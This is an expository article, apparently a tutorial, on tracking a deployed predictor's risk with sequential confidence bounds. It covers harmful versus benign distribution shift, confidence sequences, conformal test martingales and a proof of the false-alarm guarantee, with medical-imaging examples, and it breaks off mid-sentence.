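# Tracking the risk of a deployed model with sequential confidence bounds

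## Deployed predictors, risk and statistical bounds

A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a chest radiograph, and returns a guess about something unknown, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers normally measure how often a predictor errs before anyone relies on it. Those measurements can go out of date because the data in use may differ from the test data and may keep changing. Risk monitoring means measuring a predictor's errors after deployment and raising an alarm if they grow too much. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a monitor that compares a statistical upper bound on the error before deployment with a lower bound on the error in use, and updates the lower bound as new results come in.

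Medicine has some of the best-measured cases of the problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest radiographs from American hospitals and then tested them elsewhere. One network, trained on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, scored an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients. (The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) It scored 0.717 on radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 0.756 on a set from Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to show whether that drop was real.

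The amount of performance a predictor loses on outside data varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six studies, and performance was lower on outside data in all six. In one, specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%; in another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. A loss is not inevitable, however. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated one commercial model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to local records. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the developer had reported 0.83 to 0.86. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

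Wong and colleagues sensibly advise each hospital to validate the model locally, but a validation only describes the period in which it took place. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA, which regulates medical software in the United States, points out that developers evaluate many such devices on past data or static benchmarks, and that these methods are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic.

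### Loss and risk

Write $f$ for the predictor, $X$ for an input and $Y$ for the correct answer, or label. A loss $\ell(f(X), Y)$ is a number that grades one prediction against its label. The simplest choice is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the expected loss, that is, the average over the whole population from which the cases come:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right].$$

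With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow any loss that stays within fixed limits. They need the limits because, if the loss on a single case could be arbitrarily large, no number of cases with small losses would rule out a rare case with a very large one. The AUC is not a loss of this kind because it is computed from pairs of patients instead of single predictions, so a hospital that wanted to monitor the pneumonia network would have to choose a loss first.

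The measured risk depends on the choice of loss. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, reports a test of a pneumonia model for children in Guangzhou on radiographs from a collection with sources in Qatar and Bangladesh. The error rate rose from 2.1% to 20.5%, but the model still detected 99.4% of the pneumonias. Nearly all of its errors on the new images were healthy lungs classified as diseased. If the loss had counted only missed pneumonias, the measured risk would have stayed very low.

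The source distribution is the distribution of labelled data on which someone established that the model performs acceptably, and the model's risk on it is $R_S$. The target distribution is the distribution of data the model receives after deployment, and its risk on that distribution is $R_T$. Neither risk is known exactly. Developers estimate $R_S$ with the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a hold-out sample of labelled source cases. They keep these cases out of training because a flexible model can fit the peculiarities of its training data and so make fewer errors there than on new cases.

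### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort the differences between source and target by what changes and what stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. For example, a hospital might buy scanners from another manufacturer that produce images of the same lungs with a different contrast.

Under label shift, the classes change in frequency, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai radiographs and 1.2% of the NIH radiographs. Zech and colleagues set the network's threshold so that it caught 95% of pneumonias. At Mount Sinai, it then also flagged 57% of the patients without pneumonia and was wrong on 38% of all radiographs. If only the frequency of pneumonia had changed, falling to the NIH level, the error rate would have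 risen to about 56%, because there would have been more patients without pneumonia to flag wrongly. The team measured an error rate of 82% on the NIH data, with the threshold reset to catch 95% of pneumonias there too, so something besides label shift must have contributed.

Under concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai radiographs counted a case as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites applied a stricter standard, so the same image could have received a different label there.

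Real changes rarely fit only one of these types. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic, which makes a disease more common while mutations alter its symptoms. Their monitor uses only the losses, so it works without identifying the type of shift.

### A bound on an unknown risk

An empirical risk is estimated from a finite sample, so it can be too low by chance. A confidence bound allows for this. Suppose a classifier labels all 100 hold-out radiographs correctly. Its empirical risk is 0, but its true risk may well be higher. If the true risk were 3%, the probability of 100 correct labels would be $0.97^{100}$, just under 5%, and for any higher risk it would be smaller still. So 3% is a 95% upper confidence bound on the true risk. Either the true risk is below 3%, or the sample gave a result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

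The same reasoning works when there are some errors. Ten errors in 100 cases give an upper bound of about 16%, and 100 errors in 1,000 cases give about 12%. The empirical risk is 10% both times, but the bound is lower for the larger sample because chance affects its error rate less.

The 95% describes the procedure rather than any particular bound it produces. Over many hold-out samples, the procedure yields a bound below the true risk at most 5% of the time. This permitted failure rate is usually written $\delta$, here 0.05. A lower confidence bound is a value that lies above the true risk with probability at most $\delta$. A monitor needs an upper bound on $R_S$ and a lower bound on $R_T$, so that it raises an alarm only when the data show a rise even under the interpretation most favourable to the predictor.

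### Tests, false alarms and power

A hypothesis test uses data to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data provide strong evidence against it. For a deployed model, the null hypothesis is that the risk has not risen by more than some tolerance, and rejecting it raises an alarm. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one.

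Suppose a hospital knows that its classifier's risk was exactly 10%, tolerates no increase, and collects correct labels for 100 new patients. It decides to raise an alarm if there are 16 or more errors. If the risk is still 10%, this will happen about 4% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. If the risk has doubled to 20%, the test has a power of 87%. If it has risen only to 15%, the power is 43%, so the hospital will miss the change more often than not. Lowering the threshold to 13 errors would catch the rise to 15% about three times in four, but would increase the false-alarm rate to 20%. With a fixed amount of data, lowering the threshold increases both power and false alarms. The usual way to gain power without more false alarms is to collect more labels.

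### Looking after every observation

The calculation above holds for a hospital that fixes the number of patients in advance and looks at the result once. A monitor checks the result each time a new label arrives, with no number of patients fixed in advance, and any check can raise an alarm.

Each extra look at the data adds a chance of a false alarm. If a hospital ran a test every week on new patients, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. If it instead kept adding patients to the same pool and tested the whole pool each time, the chance would grow more slowly, because successive tests would share most of their data. But the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray from their mean, implies that an ordinary 95% bound, recomputed forever, will still eventually be wrong with probability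 one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the effect of checking a bound repeatedly. They drew 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations with a known mean of 0.6 and computed a textbook lower bound with a permitted failure rate of 10%. The bound's failure rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, but when they checked it repeatedly as the data came in, the share of sequences in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%.

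An obvious fix is to divide the permitted failure rate among the looks. This is valid, but it makes the bounds wider than necessary because it ignores how much data the looks share. The hundredth look, for example, has 99 of its 100 observations in common with the one before. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, each look's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number. If the total is 5%, the hundredth look is allowed a failure rate of only three in a million, so its bound is very wide.

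Confidence sequences deal with the problem directly. A confidence sequence is a sequence of bounds, one for each moment, that are all valid at once with a stated probability. Write $L_t$ for a lower bound computed after $t$ observations and suppose for the moment that the target risk is constant. An ordinary bound satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(L_t \le R_T) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for each } t,$$

and a confidence sequence satisfies

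$$\mathbb{P}(L_t \le R_T \text{ for every } t) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A confidence sequence holds at every $t$ simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, while an ordinary bound has that guarantee only at each $t$ separately. If a thousand hospitals monitored the same model with ordinary bounds and $\delta = 0.05$, up to about 50 of them would have a wrong bound on any given day. They would not always be the same 50, so the number that had ever had a wrong bound would keep growing over the years. With confidence sequences, the expected number of hospitals that ever have a wrong bound is at most 50. A hospital can therefore check its bound whenever it likes, and stop or continue monitoring for any reason, without raising its probability of ever having a wrong bound above 0.05.

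This freedom requires somewhat wider intervals. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) found the increase to be modest. One of their constructions stayed within twice the width of the textbook interval while the sample size grew by five orders of magnitude.

### From Wald's test to deployed models

Sequential testing began with Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. A preliminary version had appeared two years earlier in a restricted report of a wartime research group at Columbia University, according to Lai (2009), *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*. Wald's test compares two hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Sampling continues until the ratio leaves a fixed interval, and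 the end at which it leaves determines which hypothesis is accepted. Computing the ratio requires specifying both distributions in full. Someone monitoring a deployed model can rarely do that, as Podkopaev and Ramdas point out, because neither the old distribution of the losses nor the new one is known.

Accounts of confidence sequences usually start with Darling and Robbins's 1967 paper, *Confidence Sequences for Mean, Variance, and Median*. However, Paulson's *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations* (1969) traced the first such sequences to a chapter of Wald's book and credited Darling and Robbins with new types. Much of the later work assumed a particular family of distributions, such as the normal or the binomial. The sequences of Howard and colleagues don't need that assumption. For bounded observations, they also cover an average whose underlying mean changes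 from one observation to the next, as happens when a deployed model's data drift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas applied these tools to deployed models in a paper they posted in 2021 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses the same problem for a stream that starts out like the source data and changes later. The bounds are still improving. In *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, Chugg and Ramdas (2025) derived one that, at sample sizes up to about a million, was the tightest explicit formula they had found for tracking a changing mean.

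## Harmful shifts, benign shifts and the hypothesis being tested

With a confidence sequence, a hospital can check its data as often as it likes, but it still has to decide what to test for. The simplest test, for any difference between the source and target data, would raise many unnecessary alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. If the hospital starts to admit mostly young adults, the inputs change, but the model works as well as before because the training data contain plenty of young adults and their risk is easier to predict. But if a new microbe is especially severe in children, the model's predictions for children become wrong and someone has to act.

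Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a change that could do no harm. The chest-radiograph networks they studied turn an image into 1,024 numbers, which a final layer combines into a score for each disease. They moved these numbers in a direction that does not affect the final layer's output, so every score stayed the same up to rounding error. A test on a compressed version of the numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the scores raised none.

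More data gives a test more power, so a busy hospital that tests for any difference will eventually detect differences too small to matter.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore define harm by its effect on the risk. A shift is harmful if

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon,$$

where the tolerance $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is the increase in risk that the user is willing to accept. Every other shift, including one that lowers the risk, is benign and leaves the null hypothesis true. With the 0–1 loss, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ means that a loss of up to five percentage points of accuracy is acceptable. The choice depends on what errors and interruptions cost, and statistics cannot settle it.

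### A two-class example

One of the simulated problems that Podkopaev and Ramdas use is simple enough to work out by hand. Each case has two coordinates and belongs to class 0 or class 1. Both classes are normally distributed with identity covariance, so within each class the coordinates are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Class 0 is centred at $(-1, 0)$ and class 1 at $(1, 0)$. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help tell them apart. In the source distribution, a quarter of the cases belong to class 1.

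The rule with the lowest error rate on the source predicts class 1 whenever that class is the more probable one given the first coordinate $x_1$, that is, when

$$0.25\, e^{-(x_1 - 1)^2/2} > 0.75\, e^{-(x_1 + 1)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms reduces this to $2x_1 > \ln 3$, or $x_1 > 0.549$. The boundary lies to the right of the midpoint between the classes because class 0 is more common, so a doubtful case is more likely to belong to it.

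The rule gets a class 0 case wrong when $x_1$ lands more than 1.549 standard deviations above that class's mean, which has a probability of 0.061. It gets a class 1 case wrong when $x_1$ falls more than 0.451 standard deviations below the mean of class 1, which has a probability of 0.326. If class 1 has share $\pi$, the error rate is

$$R(\pi) = 0.061\,(1-\pi) + 0.326\,\pi \approx 0.061 + 0.265\,\pi.$$

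The source risk is $R(0.25) \approx 0.127$. Suppose that after deployment only $\pi$ changes, which is a label shift. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shift becomes harmful once the risk exceeds 0.177, which happens when $\pi$ exceeds about 0.44. At $\pi = 0.75$ the risk is 0.260, about twice the source risk. If class 1 becomes rarer, the risk falls, reaching 0.087 at $\pi = 0.10$.

Whether a label shift is harmful depends on the predictor as well as the shift. If the classes had been equally common on the source, the boundary would have been at zero and the error rate 0.159 within each class, so no change in $\pi$ would have affected the risk. The distance between the classes matters too. In another of Podkopaev and Ramdas's examples, the centres are at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ and the share of class 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3. A test for any change would easily detect this large shift, yet the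 error rate of the best source rule rises only from about 2.1% to 3.0%.

### Four versions of the null hypothesis

That last rise is well within a tolerance of five percentage points, but it is also a 46% relative increase, so a user who thinks in proportions might want an alarm. The framework can test several null hypotheses, and the table shows what each would mean in the two-class example.

| Version | Null hypothesis | When it is false in the example |
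|---|---|---|
| Absolute increase | $R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, when $\pi$ exceeds 0.44 |
| Relative increase | $R_T \le (1+\varepsilon)\,R_S$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, when $\pi$ exceeds 0.30 |
| Fixed ceiling | $R_T \le c$ | With $c = 0.2$, when $\pi$ exceeds 0.52 |
| Running risk | $\bar R_t \le R_S + \varepsilon$ for every $t$ | With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, when the average of $\pi$ since deployment ever exceeds 0.44 |

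A relative tolerance is useful when the units of the loss mean little to the user, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use one to monitor the quality of predicted probabilities. When the source risk is low, however, a monitor would need a very large number of labels to confirm a small relative increase. For a model with an error rate of 1%, for example, a relative increase of 10% is one additional error per thousand cases.

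A fixed ceiling suits a user who has to meet an outside standard, such as an accuracy of at least 80%. It requires no source sample, because the monitor compares the target risk with a number chosen in advance. However, an alarm doesn't show that anything has changed, since a model whose error rate was 25% from the first day would also break a 20% ceiling. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a ceiling of 0.1 in its experiments, but applies it to the current risk at every step.

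The first three versions treat $R_T$ as a single number, which is only right if the target data all come from one distribution. Where the distribution keeps moving, Podkopaev and Ramdas replace $R_T$ with the running risk, the average of the expected losses on the first $t$ observations:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_i), Y_i)\right].$$

The null hypothesis is then that $\bar R_t$ never exceeds $R_S + \varepsilon$, and the alternative is that it does so at least once. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests the same hypothesis and also places no restriction on how the distribution changes from one step to the next.

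Suppose that in the two-class example $\pi$ stays at 0.25 for 300 cases and then jumps to 0.75. After 100 cases at the new share, the running risk is about 0.160 and the null hypothesis is still true, although the predictor is now wrong on 26% of new cases. After another 100, the running risk is 0.180 and the null hypothesis is false. It stays false whatever happens later, because it is a statement about every $t$. An alarm months later would not be a false alarm, even if the share had gone back to 0.25.

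### The choice of loss

As with the pneumonia model for children, whether a shift is harmful can depend on the loss. The next table shows the results for four losses under the shift from $\pi = 0.25$ to $\pi = 0.75$.

| Loss | Risk at $\pi = 0.25$ | Risk at $\pi = 0.75$ | Verdict with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 error | 0.127 | 0.260 | Harmful |
| Error with class 1 mistakes at a tenth of the cost | 0.054 | 0.040 | Benign |
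| Brier score | 0.092 | 0.180 | Harmful |
| Miscoverage of a prediction set | 0.100 | 0.100 | Benign |

The second row is a class-weighted error, in which the weight of a mistake depends on the correct label. Suppose class 1 is spam, class 0 is legitimate mail, and losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting spam through. The risk is then about $0.061 - 0.028\,\pi$, which falls as spam becomes more common. The filter makes twice as many mistakes after the shift, but most of them are now spam messages let through.

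The Brier score grades predicted probabilities. If $f(X)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to class 1, and $Y$ is 1 or 0, the loss is $(f(X) - Y)^2$. A confident wrong prediction costs almost 1, and an undecided prediction of 0.5 costs 0.25 whatever the answer. Podkopaev and Ramdas split the expected score into three terms. Write $c(X)$ for the true frequency of class 1 among all cases that receive the same predicted probability as $X$. For two classes, their result becomes

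$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X)-Y)^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X)-c(X))^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(c(X))}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}.$$

The calibration error is zero if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, for instance if class 1 occurs in 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7. Sharpness measures how far the predictions separate cases where class 1 is frequent from cases where it is infrequent, and greater sharpness lowers the score. The intrinsic uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are.

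Suppose the predictor in the two-class example outputs the true source probabilities, so its calibration error on the source is zero. The problem with $\pi = 0.75$ is a mirror image of the problem with $\pi = 0.25$, so sharpness and intrinsic uncertainty are the same in both. The whole increase in the Brier score, about 0.088, is therefore calibration error, which arises because the predictor still gives class 1 the low probabilities that were right when that class was rare.

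The last row of the table concerns predictors that output a set of labels. The miscoverage loss is 1 if the correct label is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose the set includes class 0 whenever $x_1 < 0.28$ and class 1 whenever $x_1 > -0.28$, so that cases in the middle get both labels. The correct label is then missing for 10% of the cases in each class, so the miscoverage is 10% for any value of $\pi$. A monitor using this loss would correctly raise no alarm while the error rate of the single-label rule doubled.

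Similar disagreements arise with real classifiers. Badea and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every score for a disease leaves the AUC unchanged, because the patients keep their order. But the predicted probabilities change, and some patients cross the threshold for a positive result. A user who is unsure which loss matters can monitor several at once, but must divide the permitted false-alarm probability among them.

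### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales, the best-developed alternative, are sequential tests for any change at all. Their null hypothesis is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence is equally probable. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposed using these tests to decide when a predictor needs retraining. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents them as a way to detect distribution shift in deployed systems.

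The method begins by giving each case a conformity score $\alpha_i$, which is usually a comparison of the prediction with the label. When case $n$ arrives, its conformal p-value is the fraction of cases so far that have a lower score, with ties broken at random:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : \alpha_i < \alpha_n\} + u_n\, \#\{i \le n : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n},$$

where $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, the newest case is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of one another. If the newest cases have unusually low scores, small p-values become too common.

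An imaginary gambler bets against the p-values being uniform, starting with a capital of 1. Before each p-value appears, the gambler chooses a payoff function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Someone who expects small p-values might choose $1.5 - p$. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As long as the data are exchangeable, the expected capital after the next bet equals the present capital, so the capital is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so an alarm set at 100 has a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The gambler has to bet on the p-values without seeing the full data because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, any martingale against exchangeability that uses the full data stays constant and has no power.

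These tests can be very powerful. Vovk and colleagues trained predictors of wine quality on white wines and then applied them to red wines. With one type of predictor, the gambler's capital began to rise sharply soon after the switch and reached about $10^{70}$.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested conformal martingales on the two-class example with a source share of 0.25, running each scenario 50 times. Their conformity score reflects performance. It is 1 for every correct prediction, and for wrong predictions it falls as the predictor becomes more confident.

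In the first scenario, called a cold start, $\pi$ was 0.75 from the first case. The risk was 0.260, far beyond any reasonable tolerance, but the capital did not grow. Data that follow the same wrong distribution from the beginning are exchangeable, so the test's null hypothesis was true. When the researchers put 100 source cases before the shifted ones, some of the martingales detected the change, but most still missed it.

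In two further scenarios, $\pi$ drifted slowly, rising by 0.05 after every 75 cases. In one, it went from 0.10 to 0.45. By the formula above, the error rate climbs from 0.087 to 0.180 and the running risk ends at about 0.134, so the drift is benign. In the other, $\pi$ went from 0.50 to 0.85, which raises the error rate from 0.193 to 0.286, so the drift is harmful from the first case. The martingales had little power in either scenario and behaved much the same in both, probably because the error rate rises by about 0.093 each time. A martingale compares each case with earlier cases from the same stream and does not use the source risk, which it would need to distinguish a rise from 9% to 18% from a rise from 19% to 29%. The martingales consistently detected only a sharp drift, in which $\pi$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2.

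Podkopaev and Ramdas also note that the evidence of a shift can fade. Shifted cases join the pool that later cases are compared with, and once there are enough of them, a new shifted case no longer looks unusual. Vovk and colleagues had seen this in some of their wine experiments. In one run, the capital stopped growing after roughly 900 red wines, which had become, in their words, "a new normal". A monitor can stop adding new cases to the pool, as Prinster and colleagues' does once it has detected a change in the inputs.

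### Monitoring calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses conformal p-values to monitor calibration specifically. Its method, PITMonitor, is for predictors that output a full probability distribution, such as a distribution over tomorrow's temperature. For each outcome, it computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PITs are uniform, so a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions. If the forecasts are too narrow, the PITs cluster near 0 and 1.

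PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of the PITs stays the same, whatever that distribution is. A forecaster that has always been overconfident therefore causes no alarm, while one that becomes better calibrated may cause one. Farran acknowledges this and suggests checking a histogram of the PITs after an alarm to see the direction in which calibration changed. Because the method tests only for change, it needs no source sample or tolerance, but its alarm is not evidence of harm. Someone who wants an alarm only when probabilities get worse could monitor the Brier score, though it also responds to changes in sharpness and class frequency.

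Farran ran PITMonitor on 10,000 synthetic streams with a change in the middle. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them, within the permitted 5%, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the input space and spread in stages. ADWIN, an older detector, was faster in all three cases and had fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee that covers an unlimited stream. As in the wine data, the evidence against the null hypothesis weakens as shifted observations accumulate, so if PITMonitor does not detect a change fairly soon, it may never detect it.

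### The case for testing for any change

Some critics judge conformal martingales by a purpose they were not designed for. Vovk and colleagues wanted to know when to retrain, and a benign shift can be a good reason to do so. When $\pi$ falls to 0.10 in the two-class example, the old rule's error rate drops to 0.087, so a risk monitor has no increase to detect. But a rule fitted to the new share would lower the error rate further, to 0.070.

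Starting the martingales with few or no source cases is also a somewhat unfair test. Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations used none or 100 before the first test case, while Vovk and colleagues used about 1,100 calibration cases from the source. With that many source cases first, a stream that is bad from its first day no longer looks exchangeable.

Scores that use the labels bring these tests closer to a test for harm. In the wine experiments, the capital grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy also fell the most. Vovk and colleagues add that such scores will not reveal a moderate change in the inputs if the predictor is robust to it, which they consider correct because no retraining is needed. However, the tests can still raise an alarm over a benign shift. Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a medical-expenditure survey so that the prediction intervals contained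 the true value more often than before, and a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm.

The same team found that standard conformal martingales detected harmful changes faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. They simulated harmful changes in the relation between inputs and labels in three datasets and limited the false-alarm probability to 1%. The martingales needed 115, 192 and 170 observations on average to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied to miscoverage with a tolerance of zero, needed 475, 608 and 813. Part of the gap probably arises because the miscoverage loss records only whether the true value fell outside the interval, whereas a conformity score can use the size of every error. A user who wants to know about a change quickly and does not mind investigating some harmless ones has good reason to prefer the martingale.

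Tests on the inputs alone can also run before any labels exist. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest radiographs taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after the arrival of COVID-19. The average AUC of a classifier for 14 conditions barely changed, so the shift was benign by that measure, but a test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave with some delay. Kore and colleagues argue that such an alarm is still a useful prompt to collect labels and re-evaluate the model, especially where diagnoses take weeks to confirm. They also warn that a classifier may label a disease it was never trained on as normal, and a loss computed on a fixed list of conditions would not count this error.

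The warning is only early if there are enough images. When Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the proportion of male patients, their test did not detect even large increases with samples of 500 radiographs. With 4,000, it detected an increase of 40%. A large radiology provider collects that many in days, but a small one may need months.

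## The alarm rule and its false-alarm guarantee

To set up a monitor, the user chooses a loss, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a false-alarm probability $\delta$. The user then divides $\delta$ into two parts, $\delta_S$ for errors in the bound on the source risk and $\delta_T$ for errors in the bounds on the target risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically give each of them half. Their algorithm has three steps:

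1. Before deployment, compute $U_S$, an upper confidence bound on $R_S$, from the hold-out sample. The probability that $U_S$ lies below $R_S$ is at most $\delta_S$.
2. After each new labelled observation, compute $L_t$, a lower bound on the running risk $\bar R_t$, from all the losses since deployment. These bounds form a confidence sequence, so the probability that any of them ever lies above the running risk is at most $\delta_T$.
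3. If $L_t > U_S + \varepsilon$, reject the null hypothesis and raise an alarm. Otherwise, wait for the next label.

In the two-class example, $R_S$ is 0.127. With a hold-out sample of 1,000 cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained a $U_S$ about 0.025 above the empirical risk. If the empirical risk equals $R_S$, then $U_S$ is 0.152, and with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the monitor raises an alarm once $L_t$ exceeds 0.202. If the share of class 1 rises to 0.75, the target risk is 0.260, so the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough labels to bring $L_t$ within about 0.058 of that risk.

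For a relative increase, the condition in step 3 becomes $L_t > (1+\varepsilon)\,U_S$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold in the example is 0.167. For a fixed ceiling $c$, the condition is $L_t > c$, so the user can allocate all of $\delta$ to the target.

Labels often arrive in batches, for instance when a laboratory returns a week's results together. Checking $L_t$ only after each batch can delay a true alarm, but it cannot raise the false-alarm probability because it only removes opportunities for an alarm. Zhang and colleagues instead treat each batch's average loss as a single observation. Their running risk averages over batches, so a batch of 10 labels counts as much as a batch of 1,000.

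The rule also works for a model that changes during use. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. They compute $L_t$ from the losses of the version of the model that made each prediction, and keep the original model's $U_S$. The open-source library MAPIE includes the basic rule for models with at least some labels.

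### Proof of the guarantee

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{H_0}\left(\exists t \ge 1 : L_t > U_S + \varepsilon\right) \le \delta_S + \delta_T = \delta.$$

Suppose first that all the bounds are correct, so that $U_S \ge R_S$ and $L_t \le \bar R_t$ for every $t$. Under the null hypothesis, $\bar R_t \le R_S + \varepsilon$ for every $t$. Together, these give

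$$L_t \le \bar R_t \le R_S + \varepsilon \le U_S + \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the target bounds are correct, the second because the null hypothesis is true, and the third because the source bound is correct. So $L_t$ never exceeds the threshold and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires either that $U_S$ lies below $R_S$ or that some $L_t$ lies above $\bar R_t$, which means that

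$$\mathbb{P}_{H_0}(\text{false alarm}) \le \mathbb{P}(U_S < R_S) + \mathbb{P}(\exists t \ge 1 : L_t > \bar R_t) \le \delta_S + \delta_T.$$

The proof starts with the union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of two events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The relative version has the same proof, with the chain $L_t \le \bar R_t \le (1+\varepsilon)R_S \le (1+\varepsilon)U_S$.

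The union bound makes the guarantee only slightly conservative. If the hold-out sample is independent of the data in use and each half of $\delta$ is 2.5%, the probability that at least one bound fails is at most 4.94%, compared with the 5% in the guarantee. The guarantee is also conservative because a small error in one bound is usually not enough to cause an alarm. If nothing has changed since deployment, the running risk in the example is still 0.127, and $L_t$ would have to exceed it by 0.075 to reach the threshold of 0.202. The false-alarm probability can come close to $\delta$ only if the running risk is near $R_S + \varepsilon$.

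The limit applies to the whole life of the monitor. If $N$ is the time of the first alarm, with $N = \infty$ if there is none, the guarantee is that $\mathbb{P}_{H_0}(N < \infty) \le \delta$. Howard and colleagues show that a confidence sequence is also valid at a time chosen in hindsight. An auditor can therefore search the records for the worst-looking week and still rely on the bound for that week.

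The proof holds for any bounds $U_S$ and $L_t$ with the stated error probabilities, so a user can replace either with a tighter one and get earlier alarms under the same guarantee.

### Why only the target bound must hold at all times

The user computes $U_S$ only once, so comparing it with many values of $L_t$ does not increase the probability that it lies below $R_S$. An ordinary confidence bound is therefore enough for the source, and Schirmer and colleagues use one. If a hospital kept enlarging its hold-out sample and recomputing $U_S$, it would need a confidence sequence for the source as well.

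Each new $L_t$, however, is another chance of an error, and the proof requires a limit on the probability that an error ever occurs. An ordinary lower bound limits the error probability only at each separate $t$. Adding these probabilities doesn't give a useful limit, because with $\delta_T = 0.025$ the sum reaches 1 after 40 looks.

Clinical trials had this problem long before machine learning did. If a trial compares two equally good treatments and its organisers repeat a 5% test as results accumulate, the chance that at least one test shows a significant difference is 19% with 10 tests, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000. Pocock (1978) gave these figures in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, and also reanalysed a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five tests. By the fifth, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and in 31 of 59 on the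 other. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.04, but with five tests the p-value would have to be below 0.0158 to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation of repeated looks showed the same effect for a lower bound. Each observation was 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The ordinary bound, which soon exceeded its permitted error of $\delta = 0.1$, comes from the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many observations is approximately normally distributed:

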